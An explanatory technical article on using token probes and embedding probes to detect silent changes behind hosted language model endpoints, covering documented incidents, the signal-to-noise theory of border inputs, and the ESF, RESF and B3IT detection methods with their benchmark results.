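# Token probes and embedding probes for detecting changes in language models: cost, access and sensitivity

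## What are token probes and embedding probes?

Token probes and embedding probes are test inputs used to check whether a hosted language model has changed. Most people who build on a large language model don't have a copy of it. They send text to an endpoint, a named address on a provider's servers, and get text back. The name can stay the same for months while the provider retrains the model, compresses its weights to save money, edits the instructions that precede every conversation or moves the model to different chips. A tester can check for such changes by sending a chosen input, saving the answer, then sending the same input some weeks later and comparing the two answers.

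A token probe is an input made of ordinary text or of tokens, the numbered units into which a model splits text. The tester picks it because the model's answer shifts when the model changes. An embedding probe is an input made of vectors, which are long lists of numbers, that the tester supplies in place of the model's usual token vectors. These vectors need not match any word or token.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that model changes matter to developers, who want their applications to keep working, and to researchers, who want to repeat their experiments. They also matter to regulators, who tend to assume after assessing a model once that the company keeps serving the same one.

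### Endpoints that changed under the same name

Anthropic's Claude models had three unintended changes of this sort in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the first to 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers meant for an upcoming version that could read much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the third sometimes excluded the most probable next word from consideration.

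Users complained from early August, and Anthropic opened its investigation late in the month. The company admits that its own evaluations did not detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An outside tester would have had trouble too. If someone had sent ten probes, each with an independent chance of reaching a wrong server, the chance that at least one got there would have been about 8% at a misrouting rate of 0.8%, and about 83% at a rate of 16%. The real odds were less evenly spread because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, its follow-ups tended to go there as well.

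Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, changed in a different place, its instructions. xAI traced three incidents in 2025 to these instructions, mainly to the system prompt, which is the standing text that an operator puts before a conversation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that, according to xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, an employee made an unapproved edit in February. In May the bot began to bring up South African racial politics in unrelated threads. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. In July an update to surrounding code restored outdated instructions, and Grok posted antisemitic replies. xAI said the update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific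 behavior'* (2025).

xAI said of the July incident that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that NDTV quoted. So a user could have received very different answers from an identical set of weights. Nor did disclosure settle the matter. xAI had started to publish its prompts after the May incident, yet the programmer Simon Willison found that one of the lines it blamed in July appeared nowhere in the history of those published prompts.

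Sometimes a provider replaces the model behind an endpoint with a different one. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, gives the example of Together AI, a company that hosts open models. In January 2026 it redirected the endpoint name "Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3" to Ministral-3-14B. Together AI announced this publicly, but a program that kept calling the old name would have received responses from the new model.

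### The path from text to output

Each of these changes acts at some point on a prompt's path through the service. A prompt can be as short as the single letter "x", which Chauvin and colleagues used as a complete test prompt in 2025.

1. The service wraps the letter in a template. This adds any system prompt, along with markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the answer should start.
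2. A tokenizer cuts the wrapped text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The letter itself comes to one or two tokens, depending on the tokenizer.
3. The model looks up each number in a table and takes out the row stored there, a vector that often has thousands of entries. This vector is the token's input embedding.
4. A stack of layers transforms these vectors, mixing in information from other positions along the way. The results are hidden states, and they are distinct from the input embeddings even though both are vectors.
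5. A final layer turns the last hidden state into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.
6. The service converts the logits into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them.
7. The chosen token joins the input and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The service then turns the tokens back into text.

Step 6 depends on a setting called temperature. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

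$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose two tokens have logits of 5.0 and 4.5 and all other tokens have much lower logits. At a temperature of 1, the model outputs the first token about 62% of the time and the second about 38%. At 0.1, the split is 99.3% to 0.7%. Some services also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities at temperature 1, which here would be about −0.47 and −0.97. These carry more information than the single sampled token. A small change in the model might move each logit only slightly, so inputs whose top two logits are almost tied, known as border inputs, make good probes.

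The documented cases affected different parts of this path. The edits to Grok's prompt changed step 1, before the model ran. Anthropic's character bug and dropped-word bug affected step 6, where the service picks tokens, while its routing error sent the whole request to a different set of servers. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) change the numbers that the model uses in steps 3 to 5.

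A token probe enters at step 1 as text, or at step 2 if the service accepts token numbers directly. An embedding probe enters at step 3 and replaces the rows that the model would have looked up, so that part of the input skips the tokenizer and the lookup. Because the table has a finite number of rows, a tester using tokens can only switch from one row to another. Vectors let the tester change the input by as little as the number format allows.

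A converted probe is a mixed case that starts out as vectors but is sent to the service as tokens, which form an odd-looking piece of text. In *RESF*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025) first optimise a block of vectors, then search for a sequence of real tokens that keeps as much of the block's sensitivity as possible.

### "Same model" against "changed model"

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same input, so a tester can't reliably detect changes by storing one answer and raising an alarm whenever the next one differs. One cause is the random draw in step 6. The logits also vary between identical requests, because the other requests a server processes at the same moment can affect the arithmetic, and successive requests may run on different hardware. When Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, the returned log-probabilities fluctuated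 around an average.

Change detection is therefore a statistical test in two stages. In the reference stage the tester sends the probes, usually several times each, and stores the answers. In the detection stage the tester sends them again and asks whether the new answers could plausibly have come from the same source. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, write $\theta_0$ for the model's parameters at the reference stage and $\theta_1$ for those at the detection stage. The test then decides between two hypotheses:

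$$H_0: \theta_0 = \theta_1 \quad \text{(same model)} \qquad H_1: \theta_0 \neq \theta_1 \quad \text{(changed model)}.$$

This notation is a simplification. Read literally, it would exclude the changes to Grok's prompts, which altered no parameters, but the same paper lists system prompts and server faults among the changes worth detecting. The 2025 study of log-probabilities uses a definition that includes them, under which two endpoints are the same only if they give the same distribution of responses to every possible prompt. Testers can't send every possible prompt, so a test that detects no change may still miss one that affects only untried inputs.

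Most tests reduce the comparison to one score, which is higher for bigger differences, and flag a model as changed when its score is above some threshold. Suppose a tester runs ten comparisons and already knows which models have changed. The five with an unchanged model score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the five with a changed model score 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The detection rate is the share of changed models that the test flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of unchanged models that it flags. Both rates depend on the threshold.

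| Alarm if the score is above | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 5.5 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 7.5 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The detection rate and the false alarm rate mean little on their own, because a test can get a perfect detection rate by always raising an alarm, or a perfect false alarm rate by never raising one.

ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a test's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen changed model scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. The example has 25 pairs of one changed and one unchanged model. The changed model that scored 4 is higher than three of the unchanged models, the one that scored 6 is higher than four, and the other three are higher than all five. The changed model therefore scores higher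 in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the ROC AUC is 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

Chauvin and colleagues computed ROC AUC similarly, but on a larger scale. For 290 altered versions of five models, they ran 1,000 comparisons of each original model with itself and 1,000 of each altered version with its original. Their log-probability test reached an overall ROC AUC of 0.915. ROC AUC is useful for ranking methods but less informative about how a test will perform in service, because it includes performance at thresholds with false alarm rates that no operator would accept.

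### What the tester must see, and when

Comparisons between methods can easily be misleading if they confuse two kinds of access. Construction access is what the tester must see of the original model to make the probes. Query access is what the tester must be able to send to the service and read back during the test. Each can be black-box (text in and text out only), white-box (weights and gradients, which measure how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the output) or something in between.

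Preparing the test can require much more access than running it. Hu and colleagues assume that the model's owner makes the probes with full access to the weights and gradients, then gives them to a trusted third party to keep. Anyone can then run the test through an ordinary text interface. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides access in the same way and describes its method as black-box tamper detection, while the 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues classifies the same method as white-box. Both descriptions are fair, since "black-box" refers to running the test and "white-box" to preparing it.

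An ordinary customer of a closed model cannot build probes that require gradients, because nobody outside the company has the gradients. The customer needs either probes that the owner has made and released, or a method that finds probes through the text interface alone, as Chauvin and colleagues do with border inputs.

"Gray-box" can describe extra access to either a model's outputs or its inputs. In the literature on change detection, it usually means that the service returns log-probabilities along with its text. About 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so when Chauvin and colleagues checked in 2025. The term can also describe a service that accepts input embeddings but keeps its weights hidden. A service might return log-probabilities for every token but not accept embeddings, in which case a tester could not use an embedding probe there without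 first converting it to tokens.

### Detecting a change and identifying a model

Change detection tests whether an endpoint still behaves as it did at the reference stage, and ideally it reacts to any difference, however small. Model identification tests whether an endpoint serves the model it claims to serve, or one derived from it, so small differences should ideally not affect the result.

Researchers use "fingerprint" for two tools with opposite requirements. In change detection, a fingerprint is a stored sensitive input with its expected outputs, and the model's outputs should stop matching them when someone modifies the model. An owner who wants to prove that a rival copied a model needs a fingerprint that survives modification. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SRAF*, criticize earlier ownership fingerprints for being fragile when someone modifies the model, but a change detector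 needs that fragility.

*API-TAIL* (2026), an audit by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, shows how much variation an identification test has to tolerate. It aims to catch providers who answer a fraction of requests with a cheaper model. But honest providers choose their own temperatures, add repetition penalties and insert default system prompts, mostly without documenting them. The audit therefore treats a range of settings as legitimate and sets its alarm threshold high enough to tolerate them all. If that range had not included penalty settings, even the model developer's own endpoint would have failed. A change detector should report a new system prompt, like the one that made headlines in Grok's case, but this audit counts it as normal variation.

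The approach kept false alarms at or below 6.9% on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints in the evaluation, and with 200 requests it usually caught a provider that used a substitute model for 10% of the answers. But its tolerance makes it less sensitive. In one setting, the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model, served by its developer. The detection rate was zero when the substitute answered 10% of requests and only 7% when it answered 25%.

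Change detectors also tolerate some changes. Hu and colleagues designed their test to ignore changes in temperature, because a different temperature does not mean that anyone has tampered with the weights. In some settings, sensitivity to every change is unsuitable. *KBF* (2026), which audits relays (intermediaries that pass requests on to a model host), excludes change detectors from its comparison of methods because relays switch backends and settings so often that their past behaviour is a poor baseline.

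## What makes an input sensitive to a small change in a model?

An input is sensitive if a small change to the weights shifts the probabilities of the model's possible answers by more than a tester could attribute to random sampling. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) express this as a single number for each combination of prompt, temperature and type of change. The number depends only on the model's output, so the same theory applies to token probes and embedding probes.

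### The signal-to-noise ratio

Suppose someone moves a model's parameters from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1 = \theta_0 + \epsilon h$. The direction $h$ has one entry per parameter and a total length of 1. It describes the type of change, such as a fine-tuning run that raises some weights and lowers others, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the change. The tester sends one prompt at temperature $T$ and looks at the first token of the answer. The formula needs four more symbols:

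- $z$ is the list of logits, and $p$ is the list of token probabilities at temperature $T$.
- $J$, the Jacobian, is a table with one row per token in the vocabulary and one column per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which that token's logit changes as that parameter changes.
- $u = Jh$ therefore gives the rate at which each logit moves when the model moves in direction $h$.
- $\Sigma(p) = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ is the covariance matrix of a single random draw from $p$. It describes the sampling noise.

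Fisher information measures how much one draw reveals about $\epsilon$. It takes the rate at which each token's probability changes, squares it, divides by the probability and adds up the results:

$$\text{SNR}^2(h) = \sum_i \frac{1}{p_i}\left(\frac{dp_i}{d\epsilon}\right)^2.$$

The division is there because a rise from 1% to 2% is easier to notice than a rise from 50% to 51%. The temperature formula for $p$ gives $dp_i/d\epsilon = p_i(u_i - \bar u)/T$, where $\bar u = \sum_j p_j u_j$ is the average logit movement. Substituting this into the sum gives

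$$\text{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_i p_i (u_i - \bar u)^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\, h^\top J^\top \Sigma(p)\, J h.$$

Chauvin and colleagues prove the expression on the right with a longer derivation. The middle expression is easier to read. It is the variance of the logit movements, with each token weighted by its probability, divided by the temperature squared. If a change raises every logit by the same amount, the variance is zero and the tester detects nothing, which is correct because the probabilities haven't changed.

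This number determines how well any test can do. For small changes and many draws, the best possible test with false alarm rate $\alpha$ misses the change with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(Q_\alpha - \epsilon\sqrt{n}\,\text{SNR}(h)\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of draws, $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, and $Q_\alpha$ is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. A prompt with twice the signal-to-noise ratio needs a quarter of the draws.

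### Ties at low temperature

A tester can't choose $h$ and usually can't see $J$, but can often choose the temperature. Lowering it has two opposing effects. The factor $1/T^2$ grows, while the probabilities concentrate on the highest-scoring token, which shrinks the variance. Chauvin and colleagues show that the outcome depends on how many tokens share the highest logit, and they call the result a phase transition:

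- If one token has the highest logit, $\text{SNR}^2(h) \to 0$ as $T \to 0$.
- If two or more tokens tie for the highest logit, $\text{SNR}^2(h) \to \infty$ as $T \to 0$, for almost every direction $h$.

If a single top token leads by $\Delta$, the runner-up's probability shrinks roughly as $e^{-\Delta/T}$ as the temperature $T$ falls. This shrinks much faster than $1/T^2$ rises, so the product goes to zero. If the top tokens are tied, they keep equal probabilities however low the temperature gets, so the variance settles at a fixed value while $1/T^2$ grows without limit.

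With two tokens, the formula reduces to $\text{SNR}^2 = p(1-p)g^2/T^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the first token and $g$ is the rate at which the gap between the two logits changes. If the tokens start exactly tied, a change that widens the gap by 0.05 in favour of the first token raises its probability from 0.5 to about 0.512 at $T=1$, and to about 0.993 at $T=0.01$. But if the first token's logit was already higher by 1, the odds of the second token at $T=0.01$ were about one in $10^{43}$ before the change, and no practical number of requests would show a difference.

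Lowering the temperature greatly reduces the number of requests needed. At $T=1$, a tester would need about 17,000 draws to catch the change 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate, even knowing in advance which token the change favoured. At $T=0.01$, ten draws would be enough. All ten give the same token about 94% of the time if the model has changed, compared with about 0.2% of the time if the tie is intact.

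Near-ties behave less simply. The table gives $p(1-p)/T^2$, the squared ratio when $g=1$, for three starting gaps.

| Starting gap | $T=1$ | $T=0.1$ | $T=0.01$ | $T=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact tie) | 0.25 | 25 | 2,500 | 250,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 23.5 | 66.5 | ≈ 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.005 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |

For a near-tie, the ratio rises as the temperature falls, then drops sharply. In the two-token formula, it peaks when $T$ is about 0.42 times the gap. A tester who sets the lowest available temperature therefore relies on inputs with exact or almost exact ties.

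Chauvin and colleagues observed many exact ties, even though two real numbers computed separately have zero probability of being equal. They attribute the ties to the limited precision of computer arithmetic and to small variations between identical requests. Limited precision alone can produce a tie. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.03 and 19.98 both become 20. The same rounding limits how small a change the tie can reveal. If a change raises one of the tied logits by 0.05, it has roughly a 40% chance of pushing that logit to the next step, which breaks the tie completely at low temperature. Otherwise the rounded logits stay the same.

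A temperature of exactly zero is also a special case, because the formula for $p$ would divide by zero. Chauvin and colleagues found that many of the commercial endpoints they tested behaved differently at $T=0$ than the limit as $T$ approaches zero would suggest. They suspect that the serving software has separate rules for that setting.

The condition "almost every direction" also calls for caution, because real changes aren't made in random directions. The proof shows that the last layer's weights alone are enough to break a tie, so a change in a randomly chosen direction will break it with probability one. But if someone edits only the input embedding of a token that doesn't occur in the prompt, and the model doesn't reuse its input table as its output layer, no logit changes, so even a perfect tie remains. An engineer could easily make such an edit, even though it has zero probability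 under a random draw of $h$.

### ESF: the size of the gradient

The formula suggests looking for ties, which a tester can do from output text alone. An owner with access to the weights could instead look for inputs with a large $J$. Bai and colleagues do this in ESF. They define the sensitivity of an input $x$ as the Frobenius norm of the gradient of the model's output with respect to its weights $W$:

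$$S(x,W) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W} \right\rVert_F.$$

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the output $f$ is the list of logits, the gradient is the Jacobian $J$, so its Frobenius norm measures how far the logits can move but doesn't account for the sampling noise $\Sigma(p)$.

Maximising a gradient by gradient ascent requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large model. Bai and colleagues avoid them in two steps. They first argue that the sensitivities of different layers rise and fall together, so that optimising one layer would be enough. Their proof gives upper and lower bounds on the ratio between two layers' sensitivities, but the gap between these bounds widens with every layer in between. If each layer contributed a factor of two, the bounds would differ by a factor of about a million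 after twenty layers, so one layer's sensitivity could still fall while another's rises. Their experiment on Qwen-2.5-0.5B provides better evidence, because the gradients of the last layers and of the whole model followed a consistent trend.

The other step uses the form of the last layer, which computes the logits as $z = W_L r + b$, where $r$ is the last hidden state. The derivative of each logit with respect to its own row of $W_L$ is simply $r$, and its derivative with respect to the other rows is zero. With $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary, the last layer's sensitivity is therefore

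$$S_L = \sqrt{|V|}\,\lVert r \rVert_2.$$

Since $|V|$ is fixed, ESF looks for inputs that make the last hidden state as long as possible, which takes only first derivatives.

The proof by Chauvin and colleagues that ties work in almost every direction contains an expression that connects this shortcut to the signal-to-noise ratio. They use it for exact ties, but the same algebra applies to any $p$. Adding up $\text{SNR}^2$ over all independent directions in the last layer's weights gives

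$$\frac{1}{T^2}\,\lVert r \rVert_2^2\left(1 - \sum_i p_i^2\right).$$

ESF raises $\lVert r \rVert$ but does not account for the bracket, which measures how spread out the model's token probabilities are. The bracket equals 0.5 for a two-way tie and falls towards 0 as one token's probability approaches 1. Doubling $\lVert r \rVert$ multiplies the first factor by four, but the product is still negligible if a dominant token at low temperature has reduced the bracket to $10^{-43}$.

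Bai and colleagues prove that higher sensitivity means a larger expected shift in the output probabilities, but their proof assumes that the probabilities move by at least a fixed proportion of any movement in the logits. The example with a starting gap of 1 violates this assumption, because moving the logits by 0.05 has almost no effect on the probabilities.

Another difficulty is that most language models normalise the hidden state, rescaling it just before the last layer. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) explains that this puts the rescaled vectors on a sphere, and so puts the logits on the surface of an ellipse. The lengths of the rescaled vectors therefore vary little between inputs. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports lengths around 140 for Llama-3.1-8B and between 300 and 330 for Qwen-2.5-7B. If ESF measures $r$ after the rescaling,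 there is little left to maximise. If it measures the vector before the rescaling, the vector can grow, but the model divides out the extra length before computing any logits, so the formula for $S_L$ no longer applies to it.

When Bai and colleagues optimised the hidden state, the gradient grew along with it, so the shortcut may work for a reason that the proof doesn't capture. The shortcut is somewhat less sensitive than the full gradient. In one comparison on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a single probe detected 47.6% of altered models with the shortcut and 62.2% with the full gradient.

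### RESF: the slope of the entropy

Hu and colleagues start closer to the signal-to-noise ratio. They want inputs for which the original and altered models have very different output probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between the two sets of probabilities. For a small change $\Delta = \epsilon h$, this is

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F \Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\, \text{SNR}^2(h),$$

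where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix of the model's parameters. The right-hand side follows from the definitions, and it means that the two groups are after the same quantity.

The owner doesn't know $\Delta$ in advance, so a natural target is the trace of $F$, which adds up the Fisher information over all parameters. Hu and colleagues consider that too expensive to compute directly and replace it with the gradient of the entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of its next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. RESF maximises

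$$\lVert \nabla_\theta H(x;\theta_0) \rVert_2 - \lambda H(x;\theta_0),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on entropy. The first term rewards inputs whose entropy reacts strongly to the weights. The penalty favours inputs that the unchanged model answers in nearly the same way every time.

The justification is an inequality. In the notation used above, the rate at which entropy changes is $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i(u_i - \bar u)\log p_i$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

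$$\left(\frac{dH}{d\epsilon}\right)^2 \le \text{Var}_p(\log p)\cdot \text{SNR}^2(h).$$

The published version has $(\log |V|)^2$ in place of the variance. Its proof assumes that $|1+\log p_i|$ never exceeds $\log|V|$, which is false for very improbable tokens. The form given here doesn't need that assumption. In both forms, a steep entropy slope implies high Fisher information, but Fisher information can be high or low when the slope is flat.

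The flat case matters because it includes border inputs. When two tokens tie and no others have any probability, $\log p$ is the same for both, so its variance is zero and the entropy gradient is zero too. Two-token entropy peaks at this 50–50 split, so its curve is flat there. Yet for a given logit gradient, Fisher information is greatest at the same split. The following values come from the two-token formulas at $T=1$, with the gap changing at rate $g=1$, not from a published experiment.

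| Gap | Top token's probability | Fisher information | Entropy slope (absolute) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 0.118 | 0.66 |
| 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.071 | 0.09 |

A search that maximized only the entropy slope would settle on a split of about 82% to 18%. The penalty on entropy would push the split further from a tie, because ties have the highest entropy. Of two inputs with equally responsive logits, RESF would therefore reject the one with the higher signal-to-noise ratio.

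The disagreement comes partly from how each group runs its test. Chauvin and colleagues want an input to which the unchanged model gives several answers, because they check whether one of those answers disappears. Hu and colleagues prefer a stable answer, so that an unexpected token suggests the model has changed. They claim that the chance of an unchanged model giving anything other than its top token is at most $H/\log|V|$. A tie between two tokens is a counterexample, since with a vocabulary of 150,000 the bound would be about 6% but the true chance is 50%. A weaker bound of $H$ does hold, so low entropy still makes the answer more stable. The penalty also helped in practice, since removing it cut the detection rate of a single probe from 89.4% to 64.3% in a test on fully fine-tuned, poisoned copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

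### Why vectors can match any token probe

All of these measures can score a token probe or an embedding probe, which allows a general comparison. Let $E$ be the set of rows in the model's input table, each a vector of $m$ numbers. A token probe of length $n$ reaches the model as $n$ rows from $E$, while an embedding probe can use any $n$ vectors. Every token probe is thus also a possible embedding probe, and for any measure of sensitivity $S$,

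$$\sup_{X \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times m}} S(X) \;\ge\; \max_{X \in E^n} S(X).$$

The symbol sup is the highest value that the vectors can reach or approach. The comparison assumes that both probes have the same length and surrounding text, and it covers only changes downstream of the embeddings. If a provider retrains the input embedding table, a token probe uses the new rows, but an embedding probe bypasses them.

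*Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which adapts models to new tasks by optimising vectors placed before the input, uses the same argument. It treats the performance of freely chosen embeddings as an upper bound on that of text prompts, because each vector in a text prompt has to match a real word. This argument doesn't establish how large the advantage is. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) found that freely chosen vectors consistently improved predictions but couldn't overcome every limit set by a model's training. For instance, they couldn't make a network trained on coins of every possible bias adapt optimally to a mixture of two coins. Neither paper measured sensitivity to changes in a model, so the size of the gain in sensitivity is still an open question.

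Embedding probes have a clear advantage in producing ties. If a model prefers different next tokens for two token prompts of equal length, moving gradually from the embeddings of one prompt to those of the other changes the logits continuously. The preferred token must therefore switch somewhere along the way, and at that point two tokens tie for the top. Token prompts cannot be varied continuously like this. But if some token prompt already produces an exact tie, the signal-to-noise ratio goes to infinity for both kinds of probe as the temperature falls, and the inequality no longer distinguishes them.

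The inequality also doesn't show how much compute it takes to find a good probe. It compares the best inputs that exist, but a real search returns only the best input it has found, and a gradient search over vectors may well return a worse one than a search over tokens that uses little compute.

The signal-to-noise ratio also doesn't account for false alarms, because it counts only the randomness of sampling. If numerical variation on an unchanged server shifts the logit gap by 0.02 between two requests, an exact tie at $T=0.01$ goes from 50–50 to about 88–12, whether the tester reached the tie with tokens or with vectors.

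## How do token probes work with output text alone?

A tester who receives only text can't measure how close two logits are, but can send the same prompt several times at the lowest temperature and see whether the answers differ. If they do, the top tokens are probably tied or almost tied. Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 change detector, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), is based on this observation and needs no weights, gradients or log-probabilities.

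### B3IT step by step

1. The tester collects very short candidate prompts, because services charge by the token. Chauvin and colleagues took theirs from the vocabularies of 11 tokenizers, which cover 47 models, so a typical candidate is a single word, word fragment or symbol. For a model with an unpublished tokenizer, such as Claude, they started with strings that many of the known tokenizers encode as one token.
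2. The tester sends each candidate three times at the lowest temperature, usually zero, and reads the first token of each answer. If the three tokens are not all the same, the candidate counts as a border input.
3. The tester sends each border input another 50 times and stores the answers. This completes the reference stage.
4. In the detection stage, the tester sends five border inputs three times each, which makes 15 requests.
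5. The tester compares the new answers with the stored ones and flags a change if they differ by more than some threshold.

Three draws in step 2 will miss some good probes. If two tokens are exactly tied, all three answers agree a quarter of the time, and the tester discards the prompt. This matters little when there are thousands of other candidates. Using so few draws also helps filter out prompts with uneven splits. A prompt with a 95–5 split passes only about 14% of the time, compared with 75% for an even split. Chauvin and colleagues calculate that using three draws needs the fewest requests per border input found, unless more than three-quarters of the candidates are border inputs. That is at most two-thirds of a request fewer per border input than with two draws.

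The comparison in step 5 uses the total variation distance. If $p_i$ is the share of stored answers that begin with token $i$, and $q_i$ is the share of new answers that do, the distance is

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

Suppose the endpoint originally answered a probe with "Hello" 27 times and "It" 23 times. If the new answers are "Hello", "Hello" and "It", the distance is about 0.13. If all three are "Hello", it is 0.46, and if all three are a token that had not appeared before, it is 1. The test score is the average distance over the five probes.

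Chauvin and colleagues' theory supports an even simpler rule, which raises an alarm whenever a token appears in only one of the two sets of answers. They used the distance in their experiments because an ROC curve requires a threshold that can vary. The distance also works better with three draws, because so few answers often include only one of the tied tokens even when the tie is intact.

Sampling five probes ten times each worked better than sampling one probe 50 times, at the same cost. This is probably because a small change can leave any one tie intact, for example when rounding hides the change, but is less likely to leave all five intact.

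### TinyChange, a benchmark of small changes

To measure how well a detector works, a researcher needs models with known changes, including changes small enough to be difficult. Chauvin and colleagues created a benchmark called TinyChange for their 2025 study of log-probabilities, which used five models. For B3IT they used nine models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters, and extended the range of changes in both directions:

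- Fine-tuning lasted between 1 and 4,096 steps, with one training example per step. Some versions updated all the weights. Others used LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights.
- Pruning set a share of the weights to zero, from about one in a million to all of them. It removed either the smallest weights or a random selection.
- Noise added a random number to every weight, with a standard deviation between $2^{-30}$ and 1.

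The training examples in the original benchmark were real conversations between users and GPT-4. Chauvin and colleagues chose them because they resemble what the models already produce, so training on them should change the answers only subtly.

With LoRA, the number of training steps is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one step of full fine-tuning moved the weights a total distance of $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$, while one LoRA step moved them $4.3 \times 10^{-9}$, about 3,000 times less. It took 256 LoRA steps to move the weights as far as one step of full fine-tuning. LoRA was therefore the hardest kind of fine-tuning to detect for every method in the 2025 study.

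B3IT reached an average ROC AUC of 0.90 on the benchmark, at a cost of $2.2 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices, which covers about 131,000 requests. The next-best method that reads only text was Model Equality Testing (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which compares longer answers. Chauvin and colleagues tried it with various settings, including a temperature of zero. It reached only 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88, so they claim that B3IT is 30 times cheaper.

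B3IT still had a ROC AUC of 0.87 on models fine-tuned for a single step, even though the test reads only 15 tokens.

The average of 0.90 is harder to interpret because it depends on the mix of changes in the benchmark. Pruning every weight destroys a model, so any test should detect it. At the other extreme, noise of $2^{-30}$ would leave nearly every weight unchanged after rounding, because TinyChange stores its models in bfloat16. The benchmark also contains no quantized models or edited system prompts, so these scores are not evidence about either.

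One of the nine models, OLMo-2-7B, began its answer with the same token whatever the prompt, so no prompt could be a border input. Chauvin and colleagues instead generated two tokens and used the second, which made each request slightly more expensive.

### Border inputs on commercial endpoints

Production models are often much larger than 9 billion parameters, and their servers handle other customers' requests at the same time. Chauvin and colleagues therefore searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. They chose the endpoints from OpenRouter's list, excluding free ones and any with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, which ruled out most of the expensive flagship models.

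A search of 1,000 candidate prompts found at least one border input on 95 of the endpoints (73%). With 2,000 candidates, the number rose to 99 (76%). It reached 102 (78%) with the inclusion of models that always write out their reasoning before answering, for which the test used the first word of the reasoning. The smaller search found the full set of five probes on 86 endpoints, and the largest found it on 91.

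The method's main limitation is with reasoning models. Two endpoints on Amazon Bedrock hid the reasoning, so customers never saw the first generated token and the method couldn't start. In their abstract for the machine learning conference ICML, Chauvin and colleagues claim only that border inputs are easy to find on non-reasoning endpoints.

Whether a search finds border inputs seems to depend on how the provider runs the model as well as on the model itself. In an earlier search, Chauvin and colleagues found 50 border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own endpoint, and none on Amazon Bedrock after 14,980 requests. A plausible explanation is that a temperature of zero removes random sampling, so the answers to a tied prompt vary only if the server's arithmetic does. If a server computes the same logits every time, it breaks each tie the same way and the search misses it.

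Border inputs carry over between endpoints to a limited extent. If a prompt was a border input on one endpoint, its odds of being one on another provider's endpoint for the same model were 2.4 times those of other prompts. For endpoints serving different models, the ratio was 1.07, so a list of probes for one model is almost useless for another.

That earlier search covered 93 endpoints and found border inputs on 53. Chauvin and colleagues then sampled those 53 once a day for 23 days. To filter out brief fluctuations, they counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition.

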